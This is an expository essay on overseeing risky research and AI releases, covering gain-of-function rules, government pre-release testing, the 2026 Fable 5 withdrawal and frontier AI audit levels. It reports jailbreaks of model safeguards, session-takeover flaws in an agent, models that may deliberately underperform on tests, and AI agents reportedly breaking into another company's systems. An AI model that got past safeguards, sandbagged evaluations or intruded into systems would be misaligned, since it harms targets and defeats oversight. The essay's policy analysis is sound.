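The board reversed its position because it had come to see the research as less dangerous than it first seemed, and because it had found that its original plan would not work. Board member Ken Berns explained in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for getting the details to people who needed them, and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

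The board had named a group of readers who should see the details, but there was no organisation to choose them. If a government virologist in a country with infected poultry had asked for the methods so that she could watch for dangerous changes in local samples, someone would have had to confirm her identity, decide whether her work justified access, send her the material securely and act if she passed it on. They would also have had to treat applicants from rival countries fairly, under many different legal systems. Building such an organisation takes longer than journals and authors will usually wait. Classifying the research as secret instead could have undermined cooperation under the international treaty that bans biological weapons.

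The review also came too late to do much. The experiments were finished, the grants were spent and the journals had the manuscripts. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta in September, so anyone following the field knew that it was possible. This is the attention hazard described in the previous section, and editing the paper later could not undo it. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* adds that there was no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after scientists had submitted them to a journal. The researchers therefore faced a condition that nobody had mentioned when they accepted the funding.

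In 2007, the board proposed a system for overseeing such research. It was still waiting for an official response in late 2011, according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*.

### Moving the review to the grant application

After the bird flu dispute, the US government began reviewing risky experiments before funding them. Its policy of March 2012 covered "dual-use research of concern", meaning legitimate research that others could directly misuse to do serious harm. Funding agencies had to look closely at any proposal that involved one of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and was likely to produce one of seven worrying effects. They could require changes or refuse funding. Epstein points out that the policy would have subjected both bird flu projects to review before they began.

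A 2013 framework for H5N1 research was stricter. Proposals it covered had to meet seven criteria, and the health department, rather than the agency that wanted to fund the work, decided whether they did. This gave the decision some distance from officials who might favour the research. The agency could fund only proposals that the department approved, and it could still turn those down.

Epstein regards the most important criterion as the requirement that the virus the researchers meant to create could arise in nature. Otherwise, knowing how to fight it has little value, because the research itself is the only likely source of an outbreak. The same test is useful for AI. A laboratory that builds a dangerous capability to study defences should be able to explain why someone else would probably build it anyway.

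The table shows the main steps in US policy since then. The steps up to 2024 are based on Epstein, and the latest is based on a legal summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026).

| Date | Research covered | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | 15 listed agents combined with seven effects | Made funders weigh risks and benefits |
| February 2013 | Work that could let H5N1 spread between mammals through the air | Required approval from the health department |
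| October 2014 | Work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Paused federal funding, with a waiver for urgent needs |
| December 2017 | Proposals likely to create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | Ended the pause for health department funding and required its approval |
| May 2024 | Dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Combined the separate policies into one |
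| July 2026 | Any biological agent, if the work risks specified harmful outcomes | Banned federal funding and sent borderline cases to an independent body |

The 2014 pause on research lasted more than three years, until the 2017 framework. Under that framework, the health department reviewed just four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. This surprised the people who had helped write the policy.

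In a survey of biosafety professionals, however, 63 of 361 said their institution did work that might create an enhanced pathogen of this kind. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition, which is narrow. Alternatively, most of the research may never have reached the reviewers. Epstein finds neither explanation very reassuring.

One problem was that the rule depended on a forecast. It applied to work that one could "reasonably" expect to produce a dangerous pathogen, and some scientists objected that nobody can know the result of an experiment in advance. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments cannot wait for the results. But forecasts leave room for judgement. NIH decided that the coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell outside the restrictions, and told the researchers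 to stop and report back if a measured result passed a set limit. In 2021 Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, argued angrily over whether this was "gain-of-function" research. Paul meant any work that makes a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant work that required the special review.

Policy became much stricter after a change of government. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or review projects that might involve "dangerous gain-of-function research". On 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy that bans federal funding for such work. The policy no longer relies on a list of pathogens, so institutions must check all their current and proposed life-science research. Those that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Federal agencies have 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and the policy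 takes effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

Some scientists who wanted tighter oversight are uneasy about the new rule. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long advocated stricter rules, as saying that this one could prove too loose or too strict. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt objective criteria for deciding what the ban covers.

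AI is a small part of the new policy. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will not cut off funding for biological research just for using AI, and that an interagency group will monitor developments instead. Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, reads the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) as generally leaving purely computational work alone unless it leads to a dangerous organism. Publishing a biological AI model would therefore probably not trigger the ban, even if someone else could use the model to design a dangerous organism.

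### Ethics boards for research on people

Institutional review boards, which review the ethics of research on people, handle far more cases than any national committee. They sort proposals into exempt, expedited and full review. An anonymous survey about shopping habits would usually be exempt, a study that takes small blood samples from healthy adults could get expedited review, and a trial of a new drug would go to the full board.

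The board checks that the study design keeps risks low, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits, and that the researchers choose participants fairly. Its members include people from outside the institution. Ovadya and Whittlestone also point out that a board can review a study again while it is running, and suspend or end it. If several participants in the drug trial fell ill, the board could stop the researchers from enrolling anyone else.

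Local boards take longer to review a study when it runs in many places. Suppose ten hospitals join the drug trial, and each hospital's board has a 20% chance of taking more than three months. If the boards work independently, the chance that at least one takes that long is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. If each board also has a 10% chance of demanding a change to the plan, the chance that all ten accept the same version is 0.9^10, or 35%. Otherwise, the hospitals might have to run slightly different studies or send the revised plan back to every board.

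This repetition also builds up among local biosafety committees, which review the risk to the public rather than to participants. In *Update on policy change proposal to end Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) review*, Enama, Jones and colleagues (2012) counted more than 100 local reviews of one NIH group's experimental HIV vaccines over ten years. Another vaccine still needed local reviews after more than 20 years of human use and a completed large trial. Enama and colleagues worked at NIH, which was running such trials, so they had an interest in cutting the paperwork. Still, it seems unlikely that the later committees learned anything the earlier ones had missed.

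One remedy is to let a single board decide for every site. Since 2020, US rules have required this for most federally funded studies of people that run at more than one American site. Each hospital agrees to accept the chosen board's decision but remains responsible for tasks such as training its staff and reporting problems. Some institutions have made similar agreements for biosafety reviews.

In the example, using one board cuts the chance of a long delay from 89% to 20%. It also removes nine chances to catch a mistake, so if the chosen board overlooks a danger, participants at all ten hospitals face it. This matters less if the local boards would mostly have overlooked the same dangers.

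It is hard to count the injuries that ethics boards have prevented, because injuries that did not happen leave no record. Review is also compulsory for most medical research, so there are few comparable studies without it. Researchers can count how often a board asks for changes, but a board that asks for many may be careful or may be asking for unnecessary ones.

### What carries over to AI releases

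Grant conditions would reach few frontier developers, because private investors and customers pay for most of their work. They would apply to universities and small non-profit laboratories, whose models are mostly less capable. A system that copied only NIH's rules would therefore put the heaviest burden on the groups with the least dangerous models. Califano's instruction to the FDA suggests a better approach, because it made access to the market depend on following the guidelines. A government that buys AI services could likewise require its suppliers to follow guidelines. A ban on federal funding cannot bind privately funded researchers, and Epstein stresses that doing so requires a law, or new regulations under an existing one.

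Biologists also depend on physical materials. After Berg's 1974 letter, a company that sold the enzymes used to cut DNA asked customers, through a notice in its parcels, not to use the enzymes for the experiments he wanted to pause. Today, companies that make DNA to order can likewise screen their customers. AI developers need chips and data centres to train large models, so their suppliers could impose conditions at that stage. But suppliers lose most of that leverage once a developer publishes a model's weights, because running or modifying the model takes far less equipment than training one from scratch.

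An AI review board would also have less time than the biologists had. Most biologists kept to the pause during the 23 months it took to produce the first guidelines, but another group published a model similar to GPT-2 during the nine months of its staged release. If an AI board took two years to write its rules, people would have stopped using the models the rules were written for. The board would do better to publish rough rules within weeks and revise them often, which is close to what the Asilomar participants recommended.

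The Asilomar method of grading risks is harder to copy for AI. A strain of bacteria behaves much the same from year to year, so scientists could study it and move it to a lower category. An AI model's risk can change after release, when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. A list of dangerous models would soon be out of date, so a board would have to define its categories by what models can do. Biology has moved in this direction too, and the survey of biosafety professionals suggests how badly people can disagree about what such a definition covers. The health department had to judge a virus before anyone had made it, but AI boards would at least have test results, because a developer can test a finished model before letting outsiders use it.

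Late review has a better chance of working for AI than it had for the bird flu papers, because a trained model can stay on the developer's servers while a board examines it, provided that nobody steals or leaks it. But a developer that has spent heavily on training and announced a launch date will be about as reluctant to wait as scientists with a finished paper. It would help to agree before training which results will trigger a review and who may delay the release. The developer and the board should also decide by then who will run any restricted access. For the bird flu papers, the biosecurity board recommended restricted access before anyone had agreed to provide it.

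## What can a government do with a model before it is released?

A government can test a finished AI model before release, while the developer can still change it or hold it back. In the United States and the United Kingdom this testing is voluntary, and the institutes that do it cannot stop a launch. But in June 2026 the US government used export law to take two models off the market and persuaded another company to limit the release of a third. In August 2026 the European Commission gained legal powers to evaluate models and restrict their sale.

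### How pre-release testing works

Testing begins with an agreement between a developer and a government institute. The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached agreements in 2024 and renegotiated them. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that every major US developer was now taking part.

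The developer then gives the institute access to the model, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards. Suppose testers want to know whether the model can break into a company's network. The public version might refuse to try, which would show that the safeguards work against a plain request, but not what an attacker could do after getting past them. Testers need the less restricted version to measure the model's abilities, and the public version to see how hard those abilities are to unlock.

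CAISI's tests mainly cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, where testers can presumably use material the government would not show a company, such as the correct answer to a question about weapon design. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through a task force CAISI runs.

Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides whether to fix any problems, delay the launch or go ahead. CAISI cannot make the developer wait. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

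These evaluations have led to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who exploited them could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Launches delayed by a government institute's test results are harder to find. NIST credits the agreements with "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples.

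A worrying result does not necessarily hold up a release. CAISI's predecessor and the UK's institute tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and they published a joint report the following month. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get past the model's safeguards in most of the cases they tried. By the marginal-risk argument, holding the model back might have achieved little, since other models had the same weakness.

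The UK's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the two companies would not let the institute test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The institute's budget is about eight times the $10 million a year that CAISI receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, but the extra money does not let it test models that developers withhold.

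CAISI's director lost the job in April 2026, four days after starting. Tom's Hardware links this to White House concern about his past work at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor resigned after a few months. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and in November the Associated Press (AP) reported that it still had no permanent head. It had also been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political pressure would influence the findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

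### The executive order of June 2026

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, created a second route for testing, run by the security agencies. It covers only models' cybersecurity capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, and to decide what level of hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which would work roughly as follows.

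Suppose a company has nearly finished a model that is good at finding flaws in software. It asks the government whether the model is covered, and the NSA finds that it is. The company plans to release the model on 1 October to several banks and power companies, its "trusted partners", so that they can repair their systems before criminals get similar tools. It can let the government use the model as early as 1 September, because the order allows access for up to 30 days before the release to trusted partners. The company and the government choose the partners together.

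The 30 days end when the partners, rather than the public, get the model. The order sets no minimum period between partner access and public release, and does not specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming near the end of the 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls this the only substantive difference between the final order and a version that Trump declined to sign less than two weeks earlier.

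The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for releasing AI models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine still asked whether the government would use the review period to win concessions from developers. Officials could also widen or narrow the review by changing a secret threshold without telling anyone.

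The agencies met their 1 August deadline. An official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the tests and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House did not publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft.

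The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News covered it again. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. The framework was apparently still secret in early December 2026. Officials met leading developers on 3 December, but to discuss a separate voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

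The government has a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and an enemy could learn which attacks the NSA most fears. But this doesn't justify withholding the rest of the framework. The government could publish how long a review takes, who decides, and how a developer can challenge the result without revealing the questions.

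### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model. Anthropic designed Fable with strong safeguards for the public, and removed some of them from Mythos for selected users.

Governments helped test Fable before its launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, citing reporting by The Information, says that US authorities raised no objection when Anthropic told them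 of its plans.

The government objected after the launch, and press accounts trace the objection to a warning from Amazon. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company about security risks. The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and did not explain the threat.

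David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Fortune, 14 June 2026). Anthropic's statement does not mention a request to do either. It says that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws.

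At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive under export-control law, which restricts the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Anthropic and officials also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic said that the flaws it revealed were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 June that officials maintained the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. Both could be partly right, because a jailbreak shown to work only on an easy target may also work on a hard one. A testing institute could check this in private by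 trying the jailbreak on progressively harder targets, then report the results to both sides.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, ending the restrictions after 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. MeriTalk reports that the company had added safeguards against cyber misuse and agreed to cooperate more closely with the government. Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, Fortune, 2026).

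This is the clearest case of a finding leading a government to change a release. But the finding came after launch, and reportedly from a private company, although the government had already helped test the safeguards. The public still does not know enough about the jailbreak to judge whether the withdrawal prevented any harm.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that the government had asked the company to begin with a small group. According to The Decoder, he wrote in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The request grew out of talks with two White House offices. Lutnick also called Altman and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed.

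OpenAI announced the preview on 26 June. About 20 organisations received access, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a smaller government role than Altman's memo does. It says that the company limited the launch at the government's request and had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved each customer, as the memo says.

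OpenAI objected publicly, writing that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Altman said that he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI's tests suggested that Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at completing attacks. Sol found weaknesses in two web browsers but did not turn them into a full working attack by itself.

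According to Quartz (2026), the general release began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview, once the administration had approved it. The government did not publicly identify any test result that justified the wait or any change that ended it. The framework was unfinished at that point, and its deadline was three weeks away.

### Did voluntary review become licensing?

According to *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026), one question still open in late July was whether the framework was truly voluntary. A licensing system requires permission for an activity and penalises people who go ahead without it. The government's treatment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 fits that description. Lutnick's June directive required Anthropic to get government approval before making the models available to foreigners, and his later letter confirms that this was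 a licence requirement.

The order's ban on licensing did not prevent this because it limits only what agencies may create under the order's own section on frontier models. Under two other clauses, the order does not affect powers that agencies already have by law, such as the Commerce Department's control of exports, and nobody can enforce the order in court. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* leaves out the words "in this section", which makes the ban sound broader than it is.

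The government issued no legal order for GPT-5.6, at least publicly, and OpenAI could in principle have refused. But the government had taken its rival's best models offline 12 days before Altman spoke to his staff, and OpenAI said it consented because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". A company that reasons this way is treating the government's approval as necessary, whether or not the law requires it.

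However, both cases come from a single month, when officials had no settled procedure and new models were unusually good at hacking. The framework was meant to replace this improvisation. By 2 July the administration was negotiating voluntary release standards with developers (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). A developer may now be able to decline a review without suffering for it, but outsiders can't tell because the framework is secret.

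The claim is therefore right about the leading American developers in June and July 2026, but it hasn't been shown to describe the system since then. Ordinary licensing also gives applicants some protection. A builder seeking a permit can usually read the rules, expect an answer by a certain date, get written reasons for a refusal, and appeal. By contrast, Anthropic received a letter that did not specify the concern, and OpenAI had no published test to pass while it waited for several offices to agree.

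This informal power also works only on some releases. The government could make Anthropic switch off Fable because the model ran under the company's control, but it cannot recall weights once they are published. A review of open-weight models therefore has to finish before release.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union has put its powers in a statute, the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers must notify the Commission of their most capable models, but they do not need its approval to release them.

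The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

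If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in court.

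This procedure would have given Anthropic some of what it lacked in June, including a legal standard that the authorities had to meet. It is also slower, and few people would want officials to begin with a request for documents if a jailbreak really did let criminals attack hospitals. These powers are only a few months old, so there is little record of their use.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the release? | Can the government stop it? | What is public? |
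|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK testing | The developer | No | Some results; CAISI stopped publishing in 2026 |
| Framework under the June order | The developer, on paper | Not under the order itself | The order, but not the framework or its tests |
| US export controls, as used on Fable 5 | The developer, until the government intervenes | Yes, by requiring a licence | The law, but not the evidence in this case |
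| EU AI Act | The developer | Yes, usually after launch | The Act's rules and penalties |
| Approval like that for medicines | The regulator | Yes, by withholding approval | Depends on the statute |

### Approval like that for medicines

Some researchers want governments to go further and require approval for the most capable models before release, as the FDA does for medicines in the United States. A drug company needs the FDA's permission even to begin testing a new drug on people. It then normally runs trials in three phases, from a small safety study to large comparisons with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA examines the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug, and for which diseases. After approval, it can still require further studies or withdraw the drug.

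Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this "approval regulation". They define it as minimum standards for experiments, combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. For AI, a developer might agree on tests with the regulator before training a model, run them on the finished model, release it to a limited group and then apply to sell it generally.

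Requiring approval before release is attractive because the developer has to produce the evidence. Under voluntary testing, a government learns only what a company chooses to show it, and the company can stop cooperating, as the UK institute reportedly found. Drug companies pay for expensive trials because they can't sell the drug without them. Hatheway (2026) argues in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and that a working group designed with the companies under review cannot be independent. She cites drug trials as an example of the independent verification that AI lacks.

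Approval would also hold every developer in the market to the same standard, which would remove the unilateralist's curse within the regulator's territory. Anthropic accepts part of this case. In its statement protesting the June directive, the company said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

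Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that drug approval could simply be copied for AI, partly because the product is hard to define. A pill contains the same compound in every pharmacy, whereas developers and customers keep changing a model after its release. Requiring approval for every change would soon leave the regulator with a backlog it couldn't clear, but if no changes needed approval, people would be using versions the regulator had never approved.

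The harms of AI are also harder to measure. A drug trial can compare the number of heart attacks in two groups of patients, but nobody can run a trial of how often a model leads to the collapse of a power grid. Experts may not agree on which harms are possible, let alone how likely they are. A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, whereas a model that writes a self-spreading computer virus can harm people who never used the model. Responsibility for a model is divided among those who train it, adapt it, host it and build products on it, so it is unclear who should apply for the licence.

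Even good pre-release tests miss rare problems. If a drug causes a serious side effect in one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of seeing a single case (1 − 0.9999^3,000). If a million people then take the drug, about 100 will suffer the effect. AI testers face worse odds because attackers look for weaknesses on purpose. Fable's testers spent thousands of hours on its safeguards, but 100 million people using the model for one minute each would spend about 1.7 million hours with it. A regulator would therefore also need the power to act after release, with better procedures than those Anthropic encountered.

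Approval before sale also comes too late for some dangers. Unlike a drug in a locked laboratory, a powerful model can harm people outside the company before launch, because thieves can steal its weights and the company can use it internally for months. To address those risks, a regulator would have to set rules for training and security as well as release.

Companies object most strongly to delay. The FDA usually aims to review a new drug within ten months, which is longer than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI considered even a two-week limited preview harmful to the people who defend networks. Established companies could bear the cost of long reviews more easily than newcomers, and developers outside the regulator's reach would continue to publish open models. Licensing also gives officials power over companies they dislike. Anthropic was in a legal dispute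 with the Pentagon when the government pulled Fable, and The Decoder suggests that this tension contributed to the decision. The suggestion may be unfair to the officials involved, but they can't easily rebut it because the evidence is secret.

Most of these objections apply more to a slow licence covering every model than to one that applies only above a published level of capability, must be decided within weeks, and requires written reasons for a refusal. Even that licence would depend on tests that predict harm reasonably well, and nobody yet knows how well existing tests do this. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from other forms of AI regulation and from improvements in testing before settling on a system. That requires researchers to compare test results with what models did after release, which became harder in the United States when CAISI stopped publishing its evaluations.

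## Can hired auditors do the checking?

Private auditors could take on some of the testing that government institutes do. They could also examine things that outside testing has mostly not covered, such as a company's records and how its managers make decisions. On 29 September 2026, six American technology companies promised the White House that they would bring in outside auditors. But a company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. An experiment with factories in India measured the effect of this arrangement and found a set of changes that removed most of the false reports.

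### What an audit would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out a detailed plan for auditing the leading developers. An auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and evaluate its systems and practices against standards, including the company's own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both jobs depend on information the public can't see. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in companies accepting the plan.

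Suppose a company claims that its new model will not help anyone write a self-spreading computer virus. The auditor would first test the model itself. Black-box access, in which the auditor sends requests and sees only the answers, is enough for basic tests if the company also supplies a version with the safeguards switched off. But black-box access is a poor way to find out whether the model is deliberately doing badly on the tests, and for that the auditor needs at least a partial view of the model's internal workings.

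The auditor would then test the safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This requires permission to turn each filter on and off. It also requires information about how the company has set up the product its customers use, because the company can loosen a filter or connect the model to a new tool without changing the model. The auditor should also confirm that customers are getting the model that passed the tests, for example by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' answers.

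Finally, the auditor would check who can approve a release and what happens when a safety team objects. This would involve reading decision records and release checklists and interviewing staff. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Testing a model would not have revealed this, but an auditor who interviewed the security staff might have heard about it.

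Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess the whole company, because a sound finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. A developer's public model may be well controlled while its staff use a more powerful one with fewer restrictions. Or the public product may be secure while the company guards the model's weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without the filters the auditor found effective.

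The plan is for models whose weights the developer keeps private, and the researchers say only part of it applies to open-weight models. An auditor could still examine an open-weight model and the company's procedures before release, but could not monitor the copies that other people later modify.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ greatly in how much assurance they can provide, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues describe their own cost estimates as very uncertain.

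| Level | Length | Main access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between documents and actual practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's workings, decision records, interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed models and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
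| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

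In the virus example, an AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model could reliably help with new kinds of attack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had repeated some of the company's tests, got the same results and confirmed that managers had followed the release rules. Neither could rule out that the company had another, more dangerous model. Auditors seriously try to check whether the company is lying to them only at the two upper levels.

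Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say one of the first AAL-1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In January 2026, they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year if companies invested in it. They described AAL-3 as very difficult at that point and AAL-4 as infeasible.

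Publishing an audit's assurance level would help readers who know little about how auditors work. Many people believe that an audit of a company's accounts guarantees there was no fraud, but auditors promise much less. A government that buys an AI service after an AAL-1 audit could similarly overestimate what the audit guarantees.

An accurate audit finding about an AI product can also become misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They suggest examining things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they happen, and monitoring the live product automatically.

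### Checking a claim and approving a release

An auditor can confirm a company's claims without judging whether the release is a good idea. Suppose a company says that its model scored 40 on a test of hacking ability, and that it releases any model scoring below 50. The auditor can establish that the company ran the test properly, that the score was 40 and that the released model is the one tested. Those findings don't establish whether 50 is a safe limit or whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk.

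When auditors check a company only against its own claims, a company with low standards can pass an honest audit, and one that claims very little gives them little to check. An outside standard helps, but somebody has to write it. Even then, a bad report will not stop a release unless a law, a contract or an important customer requires the company to act on it.

Auditors would be more useful providing evidence to whoever does decide. A review board with two weeks to consider a model could start from an auditor's report instead of commissioning its own tests, and a regulator could require a report with every application. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might see only a summary.

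They also expect auditors to let companies fix problems before the results come out. This is good for safety and makes companies more willing to cooperate. But readers should learn what the auditor first found as well as what the company later fixed. Otherwise they can't tell a company that had no problems from one that relied on the auditor to find several.

### What companies and states have put in place

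Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. According to Duball, its four points include internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, enough authority for the staff who oversee them, outside assessment and an independent committee of the board. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

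CNA reported that officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce a process for implementing its internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as calling the accord nonbinding.

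The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards. In January they can test models and read documents, but they may have no agreed minimum to judge the results against. The standards are also internal, so a company could set itself a weak standard and meet it.

Each company hires an auditor of its own choosing and presumably pays for the audit. The board committee reviews compliance. CNA and Duball mention no duty to publish the auditor's findings or to delay a release after a bad report. The main consequence of a bad report may be legal. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, and an auditor's written warning would be awkward evidence against a company that had released the model anyway.

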